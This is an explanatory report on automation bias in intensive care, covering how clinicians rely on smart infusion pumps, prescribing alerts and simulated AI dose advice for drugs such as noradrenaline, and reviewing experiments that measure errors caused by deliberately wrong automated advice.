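# Automation Bias in Intensive Care: How Clinicians Rely on Automated Drug Delivery and Decision Support

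## Automated drug systems in intensive care and what automation bias means

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Researchers first described it among pilots. It matters in intensive care because nurses and doctors there work with machines that check prescriptions, limit doses, sound alarms and recommend treatments. If a machine is wrong or fails to alert them, and nobody notices, a patient can be harmed within minutes.

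### The unit and its infusions

An intensive care unit treats people whose organs have failed or may soon fail. It monitors them more closely than an ordinary ward does and uses machines and drugs to do part of a failing organ's work. It is also staffed differently. The UK's professional standards, *Guidelines for the Provision of Intensive Care Services* (Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine and Intensive Care Society, 2026), require one registered nurse for each of the sickest patients and one for every two of the rest. A resident doctor or advanced practitioner normally covers no more than eight patients, under a consultant who leads the unit. The nurse is therefore at the bedside almost all the time, while doctors and pharmacists come and go. One patient may need more than 200 clinical decisions a day, according to the same standards.

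Many of those decisions concern drugs. Intensive care patients receive about twice as many drugs as patients on general wards, according to *Medication Errors at a Tertiary Hospital Intensive Care Unit*, and most are given into a vein. A sedated patient on a ventilator cannot swallow tablets, and a continuous infusion lets staff change the dose from minute to minute. A single patient may receive a sedative, a painkiller, insulin and a drug to support the circulation at the same time, each through its own pump.

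Noradrenaline is the standard example of that last group. It is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, and staff use it when pressure falls dangerously low, as in severe infection. Half of it disappears from the blood in 2.5 to 5 minutes, so any change in the infusion takes effect quickly. The British Association of Critical Care Nurses warns in *Safe management of Inotropes and Vasopressors* that a sudden extra dose causes dangerously high pressure and that an empty syringe causes a rapid drop. Too much for too long can leave the fingers, gut, kidneys or heart muscle without enough blood.

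The arithmetic leaves little room for slips. BSUH's *Noradrenaline Infusion Rates for Adult Critical Care* (2019), a guideline from Brighton, gives the formula:

rate (mL/hour) = dose (micrograms/kg/minute) × ideal body weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (micrograms/mL)

A 70 kg patient who needs 0.1 micrograms/kg/minute from a single-strength syringe (80 micrograms/mL) needs 5.25 mL an hour. Units also use double and quadruple strengths for patients on high doses. If a nurse fits a double-strength syringe by mistake and leaves the pump at 5.25 mL an hour, the screen shows the same rate but the patient gets 0.2 micrograms/kg/minute. A quadruple-strength syringe at that rate delivers 0.4, the dose above which nurses are to contact a doctor under NHS Highland's formulary, on Right Decisions.

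### Noradrenaline from order to bedside

A doctor starts the process by entering an order in the unit's clinical information system, with the syringe strength and a target blood pressure. In NHS Highland the target is usually a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of 65 to 75 mmHg. In some units, the ordering software also includes decision support (alerts, risk scores or treatment recommendations about a particular patient), which the doctor supervises. The Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine and Intensive Care Society treat decision support as a mark of a good service, but their minimum is an information system or a plan to get one.

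A pharmacist should then check the order, often with the help of the same software. The amount of checking can depend on the patient's ward. At the Hamburg university hospital in *The impact of pharmacists' interventions within the Closed Loop Medication Management process*, the main prescribing software screened orders for interactions, doses, duplicates and allergies, and pharmacists reviewed each order before release. The adult intensive care unit used a different program with only a rudimentary dose check, and pharmacists did not validate new orders daily. A doctor who moved there from another ward and took the absence of an alert as reassurance would have been relying on a check that the software did not perform.

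Many hospitals keep the drug in an automated dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled store that pharmacy staff fill and nurses draw from. Nurses then scan barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband before giving it. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) treats the cabinet and the barcode scanning as parts of one linked system, together with electronic ordering and decision support. "Closed-loop medication management" means an unbroken electronic record from order to administration. This differs from a closed-loop system in the sense that matters for automation bias, which is a device that measures the patient and changes the dose itself. Barcodes also can't confirm the contents of a drug mixed on the ward. In NHS Highland, for example, single and double strengths of noradrenaline come ready to use, but nurses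 make up the quadruple strength on the ward.

The nurse then programs the pump. Older pumps accepted only a rate in millilitres per hour. A smart pump compares the programmed dose with the limits in its drug library, a list of drugs, concentrations and dose limits that the hospital draws up. The user can override the warning at a soft limit but cannot go past a hard limit. At Southern Health, a Canadian health authority, the library entry for noradrenaline has upper and lower soft limits, the lower being 0.01 micrograms/kg/minute. These limits protect the patient only if the nurse has picked the right entry. Nova Scotia Health's *Norepinephrine bitartrate* (2025), which uses the North American name for noradrenaline, warns that staff using the standard bag must choose the "Resuscitation Library" to get critical care limits. It also requires an independent double check, in which a second person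 repeats the check from scratch. Some hospitals avoid manual entry by sending the electronic order directly to the pump, though *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes uptake across US hospitals as poor.

Once the infusion is running, the nurse titrates it, adjusting the dose repeatedly to keep the blood pressure within the target range. NHS Highland's nurses start at 2 to 5 mL an hour and move in steps of 1 mL an hour, while Nova Scotia Health allows a change as often as every minute. At the hospital studied in *Strategies for discontinuing vasopressin and norepinephrine during the recovery phase of shock*, nurses usually cut the rate by 0.1 mL an hour once mean pressure passed 70 mmHg. In most units, this decision is not automated. The nurse reads a bedside monitor, which continuously shows the pressure measured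 through a thin tube in an artery and sounds an alarm when the reading leaves its set range. The nurse also has to judge whether a reading is believable. At BSUH, staff must tell a senior doctor or the nurse in charge if the dose doubles within six hours, a rule that depends on somebody noticing the trend.

### Four degrees of automation

The machines along this route differ in how much they leave to people.

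| Degree | What the machine does | What the person does | Example with noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Compares an action or a reading with a limit and signals | Decides and acts | A pump signals that the dose is above a soft limit |
| Recommending | Proposes a dose or treatment | Judges the proposal and carries it out | Software proposes a higher rate |
| Acting once confirmed | Prepares the action and waits | Confirms or rejects | An electronic order fills in the pump's settings and the nurse presses start |
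| Acting alone | Measures the patient and changes the dose | Watches, and takes over if needed | A controller lowers the rate as blood pressure recovers |

The last row describes a closed-loop system, which researchers have built for noradrenaline. The return of control from the machine to a person is called a handover, as is the nurses' briefing between shifts. The boundary between the last two rows depends on behaviour as well as design. If a nurse presses "confirm" every time without looking, a system designed to wait for approval in practice acts alone, and the device's specification won't show this.

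Experts seem fairly comfortable with a high degree of automation for some tasks. For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) surveyed 19 data scientists over three rounds and interviewed 61 intensive care doctors and nurses. About nine in ten of the data scientists wanted a human always in the lead for prescribing. For monitoring, 72.7% ended up favouring software that runs without human input, with people stepping in to fix problems. These percentages are odd because Bienefeld and colleagues equate one expert with 9.1%, which implies eleven answers, not nineteen. One data scientist defended automated monitoring by saying that patients would not die if it sometimes failed. That is hard to accept for a patient on noradrenaline, whose blood pressure can collapse within minutes of a syringe running out.

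### Automation bias, its two errors, and complacency

The standard definition, from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, is that automation bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). A heuristic is a rule of thumb. The bias lies in the replacement, so it can be present even when the machine is right. A doctor who sees a score that rates a patient as low risk and moves on without looking at the rising noradrenaline dose is showing automation bias, whether or not the patient later deteriorates.

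Automation bias produces two kinds of error when the machine is wrong. A commission error occurs when a clinician follows incorrect automated advice. For example, if the pressure sensor on an arterial line sits too high relative to the patient's heart, the monitor reads too low, and software using that reading may recommend more noradrenaline. A nurse who raises the dose without taking a cuff pressure has made a commission error. Warnings can also cause commission errors. The review *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* includes evidence that prescribers may abandon an appropriate prescription because of an alert.

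An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. In the syringe mix-up, for example, the pump holds a double-strength syringe but is set for the single-strength one. It calculates a dose of 0.1 micrograms/kg/minute and gives no warning because that figure is within its limits. The comparison is correct, but the patient is receiving 0.2. If the nurse takes the lack of a warning to mean that the dose is right, the error continues until the patient's blood pressure reveals it.

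Verification, which means checking automated output against an independent source before acting on it, would catch both mistakes. The independent source is the cuff for the pressure and the syringe label for the dose. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. A nurse who stops comparing the label and screen at the start of a shift because the two have always matched is complacent if mismatches are common or harmful enough to justify checking. Because nobody can verify everything, a person who rarely checks a device that almost never fails may be dividing their attention sensibly, and one missed failure is not enough to tell whether they were.

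In their review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that people stop checking automated systems mainly because their attention is elsewhere. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A nurse with a restless patient, a blocked line and a pump that has worked all night will attend to the patient and the line. In their model, complacency then reinforces itself, because when people look away from a reliable system and nothing bad happens, they look away more easily next time. A visible failure can restore some vigilance, but a very reliable system seldom has one. Parasuraman and Manzey also use attention to explain automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as a separate flaw in decision-making. A person can even look at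 evidence that contradicts the automation and fail to take it in.

They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If they are right, telling clinicians to be more careful is a weak safeguard, and as systems become more reliable, failures will be rarer but clinicians will be less likely to be paying attention when one occurs.

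### Ignoring a system that is right

Clinicians can also rely on automation too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse, or over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Disuse includes a nurse overriding a soft limit that has caught a real tenfold error, or bypassing the drug library to program a bare rate in millilitres per hour. One common cause is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after many that needed no action. With bedside monitors, this is usually called alarm fatigue.

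People learn how far to trust each signal from how reliable it has been, so it would be a mistake to sort units or nurses into the trusting and the sceptical. If most of a pump's warnings have been pointless and its silences have nearly always been safe, the same nurse will come to dismiss the warnings and rely on the silences, on the same pump and in the same shift. Attempts to reduce one failure can then worsen the other. Tighter dose limits catch more wrong doses, but they also produce more warnings about right ones, so people learn to override warnings.

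### How to tell bias from justified trust

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of automation bias. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations and 95 are right. A doctor who investigates every one and rejects the five bad ones accepts 95%, while a doctor who investigates none accepts 100%. An audit of acceptance rates would show little difference between them, because they differ only on the five bad recommendations, which the audit does not single out. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the users may be careless or the warnings useless.

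A study that wants to identify the bias therefore needs advice that the researchers know to be wrong. It also needs clinicians who face the same cases without advice, because people make mistakes unaided. If 40% of clinicians choose a wrong dose when software recommends it, and 35% choose it with no software at all, the advice has done little damage. If the unaided figure is 10%, the advice accounts for an extra 30 percentage points. The quantity of interest is this difference:

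effect of wrong advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate on the same cases without advice

To measure omission errors, researchers compare how often people miss a problem when a system fails to warn them with how often they miss it when they have no system. Even a large difference shows only that the system misled people. To show that people relied on its output instead of searching for information themselves, researchers must also record whether they looked at the evidence that would have revealed the system's error.

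*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a well-known mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that meets part of this standard. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 images with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The design's great strength is that the wrong advice was deliberate. But correct suggestions may have raised the higher scores, and without unaided readings of the same images, we can't tell exactly how much of the fall came from losing that help and how much from being misled. Trained radiologists working alone would surely get more than one image in five right, so being misled probably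 explains much of the fall among inexperienced readers.

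## Experiments with wrong prescribing alerts

In a simulated prescribing system, researchers control which drug is dangerous, whether an alert appears and whether the software checks anything, so they can compare wrong advice with no advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports such an experiment with 120 medical students in Australia. It included a condition without decision support, which the mammogram study lacked. A computer log recorded what the students looked up.

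### The experiment with 120 students

The students were in the last two years of their medical degrees, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients, a task modelled on what a junior doctor does when admitting someone to hospital. For each patient, they were given a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, exactly one of which was unsafe for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

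Every student used the software in three versions, with three scenarios in each:

- With correct support, an alert appeared when the student entered the unsafe drug and at no other time.
- With incorrect support, the unsafe drug produced no alert, and one of the safe drugs produced a false one.
- With no support, the software checked nothing, and the students knew this.

A student who got an alert could remove the drug or override the warning and give a reason. The alert linked to the *Australian Medicines Handbook*, a standard drug reference, which students could also open from the ordering screen at any time, and they had no time limit. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double check, and that they should believe the handbook if it disagreed with an alert. These conditions probably made checking easier than it is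 in working hospitals.

Students made an omission error if they prescribed the unsafe drug, and a commission error if they left out a safe drug because of a false alert. In the versions without false alerts, the researchers counted how often students left out a comparable safe drug. Each version had one simple scenario (three medicines), one simple scenario with an interruption, and one complex scenario (eight medicines).

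| Error and scenario | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Omission, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Omission, complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| **Omission, all** | **49.1%** | **8.3%** | **77.8%** |
| Commission, simple | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Commission, interrupted | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Commission, complex | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
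| **Commission, all** | **7.4%** | **5.3%** | **64.3%** |

The paper's summary is easy to misread because it reports commission errors of 51.7% to 65.8%, which look like error rates but are percentage-point increases over the scenarios with no support. The increases it gives for omission errors, 24.5% to 33.3%, are also in percentage points. In the complex scenarios, for example, 64.2% of students wrongly left out the safe drug after a false alert and 12.5% left one out with no support, a difference of 51.7 points. The actual commission error rates ranged from 59.5% to 69.2%.

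Without decision support, students missed about half of the unsafe drugs, and correct alerts prevented five in six of those misses. When the system failed to warn them, students missed more than three-quarters of the unsafe drugs. A false alert led nearly two-thirds of them to withhold a medicine that the patient needed. Students also overrode the warning in 8.3% of scenarios with correct alerts, often explaining that the patient already took the drug or that it suited the condition.

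Neither interruptions nor complexity changed the size of the bias. But students working alone did about as badly on the simple scenarios as on the complex ones, so the complex ones may not have been hard enough to show whether complexity affects the bias.

Whenever the software missed the unsafe drug, it also raised a false alert about another drug on the same list, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two errors. A student who had just dealt with the false alert might well have felt that the patient's problem was solved. Some of the 28.7-point rise in omission errors may therefore come from the false alert, and a system that only failed to warn might cause a smaller rise.

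### What the students looked up

Error rates alone don't show whether the students had stopped checking. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) therefore examines the log of handbook pages each student had opened. It leaves out the interrupted scenarios because the interruption came while students were looking at drug information.

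Students opened the page for the unsafe drug in 47.1% of scenarios with no support and 44.2% with correct support. With incorrect support, where no alert pointed to that drug, they opened it in 15.4%, about a third of the rate with no support. In those same scenarios, they opened the page for the falsely flagged drug 48.9% of the time. The alerts therefore largely determined where students looked, although students checked drugs with a warning only about as often as they would have with the software off.

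Students who checked the drug's page were less likely to make an error, but nearly half of them still did, even though the page contained the answer. With incorrect support, 82.8% of students who did not open the page for the unsafe drug prescribed it, compared with 45.9% of those who did. By coincidence, the percentages for false alerts were the same. Of the students who did not check the flagged drug, 82.8% wrongly withheld it, compared with 45.9% of those who checked. Lyell and colleagues connect the errors made after checking with the "looking-but-not-seeing" effect from other automation research. In a separate analysis, they found that students who made omission errors had put less mental effort into the task.

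Students also spent less time reading the handbook when they had decision support. In scenarios where they opened at least one page, reading took up an estimated 34% of their time with no support, 26.6% with incorrect support and 18.2% with correct support. Students who missed the unsafe drug spent slightly less of their time reading than those who caught it (24.7% against 28.4%).

Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that less checking caused more errors. The experimenters assigned the software versions at random, and look-ups fell when the alerts failed to appear, which is strong evidence that the missing alerts reduced checking. The evidence that reduced checking caused the errors is weaker, because students chose for themselves whether to look, and those who did may have been more careful or more suspicious of the drug to begin with.

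A rough calculation suggests that fewer look-ups explain only part of the rise in omission errors. With no decision support, students prescribed the unsafe drug 35.4% of the time if they opened its page and 57.5% if they did not. If those two rates had stayed the same while only the share of students looking fell, from 47.1% to 15.4%, omission errors would have risen from 47.1% to about 54%. They actually rose to 77.1%. The students who stopped looking may differ from those who never looked, which could skew the estimate. Still, it implies that many students who could have spotted the problem from memory failed to do so when the software was on, and they seem to have stopped thinking about the drugs it did not flag.

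### Goddard's review and the experiment with doctors

Students might be too inexperienced to overrule a computer. Earlier research by Kate Goddard gives some evidence about qualified staff. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) searched several fields for studies of over-reliance and kept 74 of 13,821 papers, about 30 of them from health care. Few of the 74 had set out to study the bias, and the papers rarely reported how often the advice was right.

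Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), details the four health-care studies that were similar enough to combine. In three of them, doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without an incorrect computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's continuous infusions. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases with the faulty computer output (54.1%) and in 172 of 407 without it (42.3%). The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

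This is the source of the often-repeated figure that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That increase is relative, and in these studies it meant roughly 12 extra wrong decisions per 100. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because some clinicians contributed many decisions each. In one study, 30 doctors supplied all 360 readings, so a doctor who tended to accept wrong advice was counted several times.

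The infusion study is the closest to intensive care but the least conclusive. Although the nurses preferred the computer-generated orders, they missed 38 of 72 errors in them and 29 of 72 in the handwritten ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Four other studies recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a system. In 6% to 11% of cases, clinicians replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The systems could still be worth having, because in one of these studies consulting the system led doctors to a correct diagnosis they had missed in 12% of cases and led them to drop a correct one in 6%.

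Goddard then applied this before-and-after method to prescribing. Twenty-six British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions online for 20 invented patients. After each prescription, they saw advice from a simulated system and could change their answer. The advice was correct for 14 patients and wrong for six, in random order.

Correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. Doctors corrected a wrong prescription in 68 of the 520 cases and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 27. Fifteen of the 26 doctors switched from right to wrong at least once, including two of the four who later called the system unreliable.

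Goddard reports that doctors switched to follow wrong advice in 27 of 156 cases (17.3%). This figure understates the influence of wrong advice, because a doctor whose first answer was already wrong had no right answer to give up. If doctors began with the right answer in about half of those cases, as they did overall, they gave it up about a third of the time (27 of roughly 79). Of the 364 cases with correct advice, doctors started out wrong in about 180 and switched to the right answer in 68, or 38%. So doctors were cautious about changing their answers, but they accepted good and bad corrections at nearly the same rate.

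The experiment has serious weaknesses. Goddard wanted 72 doctors and emailed about 3,000, of whom 23 clicked through to the study. No control group reconsidered the cases without advice, so doctors may have changed some answers even without it. When a doctor's first answer left out the dose, Goddard scored it according to what the doctor did next. It counted as right if the doctor then copied a wrong dose from the advice, and as wrong if the doctor then added the correct dose. That rule inflates the number of switches both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. On the other hand, writing down an answer before seeing the advice probably made doctors less suggestible than they would be in a clinic, where alerts arrive in the middle of the task.

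### How often the alerts must be right

Lyell's figures allow an estimate of how reliable alerts need to be before they prevent more errors than they cause. Adding the two kinds of error together, students made 56.5 errors per 100 scenarios with no support (49.1 omissions and 7.4 commissions). They made 13.6 with correct support and 142.1 with incorrect support, where each scenario offered two chances to go wrong. Correct support therefore saved 42.9 errors per 100 scenarios, and incorrect support added 85.6. If *p* is the share of scenarios in which the support is correct, the two balance when:

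*p* × 42.9 = (1 − *p*) × 85.6

*p* = 85.6 ÷ (42.9 + 85.6) = 0.67

The software has to be right in two scenarios out of three, because one failure cancels the benefit of two successes.

That threshold depends on several assumptions. One is that missing an unsafe drug is as bad as withholding a safe one. If missing the unsafe drug counts double, the threshold drops to 58%. Another assumption is that people react to a failure in the same way however rare failures are, which research on complacency gives good reason to doubt. In the worst case, students would accept every wrong output and make both errors each time. The threshold would then be 77%, which is still not very demanding.

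The answer depends most on the assumption that every list contains an unsafe drug. Most real prescriptions are fine, and any of them can trigger a false alert. Goddard cites a study of 36,200 prescriptions in which 1.5% contained an error. At that rate, 1,000 prescriptions would contain 15 errors. If the software catches 90% of them and doctors respond as Lyell's students did, the alerts prevent about 5.5 omission errors and the software's misses cause about 0.4 more, a net reduction of about 5. Each false alert adds 0.57 commission errors, so about nine false alerts would cancel that reduction.

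At that point about 60% of the alerts are right, and the software makes only 10 or 11 mistakes in 1,000 prescriptions. A supplier could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, though it would do no net good. The calculation again gives both errors equal weight, and it assumes that doctors keep obeying alerts when 40% are false. In practice they would probably start to override them, which would reduce both the harm from false alerts and the benefit from true ones.

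### From student prescribing to intensive care

These experiments show that wrong alerts can cause errors that people would not otherwise have made. They are a poor guide to how many such errors to expect in an intensive care unit.

The students probably made more errors than experienced clinicians would, because a consultant or an intensive care pharmacist would recognise more of the unsafe drugs without help. But the general practitioners had practised for an average of 16 years and still abandoned some correct answers. More experienced doctors switched answers less often overall, although the drop in harmful switches was too uncertain to rely on. Experience did not fully protect the readers in the mammogram experiment either.

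Because the experiment involved no real patients, it could overstate or understate automation bias in practice. Students could not harm anyone by prescribing the wrong drug, and their reward for taking part was two cinema vouchers. Real responsibility should make people more careful. But the students also had no other patients, alarms or queue of tasks, and if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that competing demands drive complacency, the bias would be worse in a busy unit.

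Another limitation is that the software was wrong in half of the scenarios in which it was switched on, far more often than any hospital would tolerate. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes a similar objection to the mammogram study. Frequent failures inflate the total number of errors, but they may also make people warier than they would be of a system that fails once a month, so the chance of missing any single failure could be higher in practice. The students had less reason to be wary than the failure rate suggests, because the researchers had told them the alerts were highly accurate and explained the experiment only at the end.

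The main difficulty in applying these findings to intensive care is that titrating a drug differs from writing a prescription. Lyell's students made one decision about each medicine, and a handbook contained the right answer. A nurse titrating noradrenaline has to judge the right rate from the blood pressure, its trend and the patient's condition, because no handbook gives the rate for a particular patient. Checking a recommendation means making that judgement again, which could make verification harder than it was for the students.

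Titration does offer one protection that the experiment lacked, because the patient's response can reveal a wrong dose. If software recommends too little noradrenaline, blood pressure falls within minutes and the nurse can correct the dose. A student who prescribed an unsafe tablet got no such signal. The signal is ambiguous, though, because pressure also falls when an infection worsens or a line becomes blocked, and a nurse who trusts the software may look for those causes first. A false alert that leads a clinician to withhold a vasopressor can also kill the patient, whereas withholding a regular tablet for a few hours often does little harm.

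The results apply best to admission to intensive care, when a doctor enters a patient's list of drugs into software that checks them, because this step most resembles the experiment. A doctor new to the Hamburg intensive care unit, with its more limited checks, would be in much the same position as a student whose software missed the unsafe drug. Working prescribers interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* themselves raised the risk of over-reliance on electronic prescribing, although interviews can't show how often it leads to errors.

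In 2019 Lyell and colleagues called for replication of their work with experienced clinicians in other settings. No such prescribing experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026, and recent research has turned towards language models and diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran between June and August 2025. The doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. The trial compared erroneous recommendations with error-free ones. That comparison has the same weakness as the one in the mammogram study, so it can't replace an experiment in which some intensive care staff prescribe with faulty alerts and others with none.

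## Simulated bedside experiments with AI treatment and risk advice

Two research groups have tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice about decisions they can't look up in a handbook, and their results seem to conflict. At Imperial College London, intensive care doctors at a simulated bedside caught most of the dangerous doses that an AI appeared to recommend. At Ohio State University, nursing students and nurses who saw misleading predictions about patients did far worse than they did without predictions.

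### Six patients and a mannequin

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive care doctors, about half of whom had less than five years' experience in the specialty. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, but vary widely in how much of each they give.

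Every case ran in the same order:

1. The doctor assessed the patient, using a handover note, a paper chart, a working monitor and a mannequin. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave standard answers to questions.
2. The doctor chose a rate of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline for the next hour, rated their own confidence and could ask for a senior doctor's opinion.
3. A screen showed the doses that the AI recommended, with four kinds of explanation.
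4. The doctor rated their agreement with the recommendation, then gave doses, confidence and any request for help a second time.
5. The doctor answered whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe, to establish some trust. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses of fluid, noradrenaline or both, such as a steep rise in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers told the doctors that the AI had performed well on old patient records but was untested on new patients.

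The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (44 of 152). The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases in which a doctor would have let the dose through but asked for a second opinion, on the assumption that the second doctor would probably have stopped it. The increase from 83% to 92% was not statistically significant.

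The lower figure is the better guide. The doctors let 13 unsafe doses through and asked for help with seven of them. That is about the same as their overall rate of asking for help after unsafe recommendations (57%), and they had asked in 40% of cases before any advice appeared. The seven requests are therefore poor evidence that anyone had sensed a problem. Asking for help also had no drawback in the simulation, whereas at night it may mean waking a consultant.

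Junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often than senior doctors (70% vs. 28%), but there was no clear difference in how often the two groups stopped unsafe doses (79% vs. 83%). These last two rates cannot average to the overall rate of 83%, so one of the three figures is probably slightly off.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then had three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and agreed to let an unsafe dose run. That is about 5%, but with so few doctors the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 18%. In a real unit, the nurse may well be the one who questions a dangerous dose, but Festor and colleagues did not set out to measure this benefit.

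### Stopping a dose and disagreeing with it

The question about stopping the dose is the study's most useful feature. Suppose a doctor has chosen 0.10 micrograms/kg/minute of noradrenaline and the AI recommends 0.14. The doctor may disagree but see no reason to intervene, because competent colleagues choose doses that far apart. If the AI recommends 0.50, the doctor should stop it. Counting disagreements alone would record both responses as rejections, whereas asking about stopping the dose separates a difference of opinion from a threat to the patient. The question also resembles the job of supervising a closed-loop system, in which the clinician has to recognise a dose that must not be given.

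The question made the task easier in one respect than supervising a closed-loop system, because it prompted the doctors to consider, for every patient, whether the dose was dangerous. A supervisor gets no such prompt and has to think of checking. The doctors recognised extreme doses 83% of the time when asked, but they would probably notice fewer unprompted, especially on a busy unit.

The doctors would have stopped 29% of the safe doses, perhaps because a "safe" dose was not always the one they would have given. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, studied 19 of the same doctors and found that their first choices differed from the group average by 0.04 micrograms/kg/minute of noradrenaline and 217 mL an hour of fluid, on average. Whether a dose is safe is also partly a matter of opinion. Other doctors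 in the researchers' department, who tried out the cases, agreed with the labels 93% of the time. Some of the 13 missed doses and 44 needless stops may therefore reflect honest disagreement about the patient.

Doctors could still be influenced by a dose they would have stopped. After seeing the advice, they changed at least one of their own doses in 46% of cases. Their noradrenaline doses changed by an average of 0.01 micrograms/kg/minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. For a 70 kg patient on a single-strength syringe, 0.08 is 4.2 mL an hour, or about four of the steps NHS Highland's nurses use to adjust the pump. Reconsideration alone is unlikely to explain a change of that size, because doctors also reconsidered after safe advice and hardly changed their doses.

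The unsafe advice had more room to move the doses, because it was much further from what the doctors had chosen. Festor and colleagues therefore also calculated influence as a fraction of the distance:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who starts at 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has moved a fifth of the way and scores 0.2. These scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors could tell the two apart when asked about stopping a dose, but there is no sign that they gave unsafe advice less weight when they set their own doses. Those who moved most towards unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have corrected some of their doses.

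### What the doctors looked at

The doctors wore glasses that tracked their eyes, and the equipment worked for 19 of the 38. Nagendran and colleagues used the recordings to examine a common hope about AI advice, which is that an explanation will help people spot a bad recommendation. The screen offered four explanations at once:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives
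- the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death
- the five pieces of patient data that counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system

Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the additional fixations were on the recommended doses. Doctors fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance.

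This is weak evidence that explanations don't help. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that nineteen doctors were too few to rule out a real difference in how closely they read the explanations. The explanations were also identical for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so even a doctor who studied them would have found little to distinguish a bad recommendation from a good one.

The doctors did not look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that doctors wanted to find out why the AI had gone wrong. But the doctors had just examined the patient and committed to a dose, so they may already have had the independent information they needed to verify the advice. Lyell's students, by contrast, saw alerts while they were still ordering. The gaze recordings can't show whether the doctors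 would have searched less if the advice had come first.

The group had found little benefit from explanations in an earlier experiment without a mannequin. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases on a computer. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients under four conditions: no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the data behind it. The recommendations came from AI Clinician, a real system trained on the records of about 17,000 intensive care patients.

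Doctors who saw the AI's advice chose doses that differed from those of doctors with no extra information by 90 mL an hour of fluid and 0.05 micrograms/kg/minute of vasopressor. Adding the explanation barely changed these differences (85 mL and 0.05). Seeing the doses other doctors had chosen had a slightly smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Neither years of experience nor enthusiasm for AI was clearly related to how closely doctors followed the advice. Nobody had made the recommendations wrong on purpose, so the experiment measured influence and not automation bias. This was one gap the mannequin study filled.

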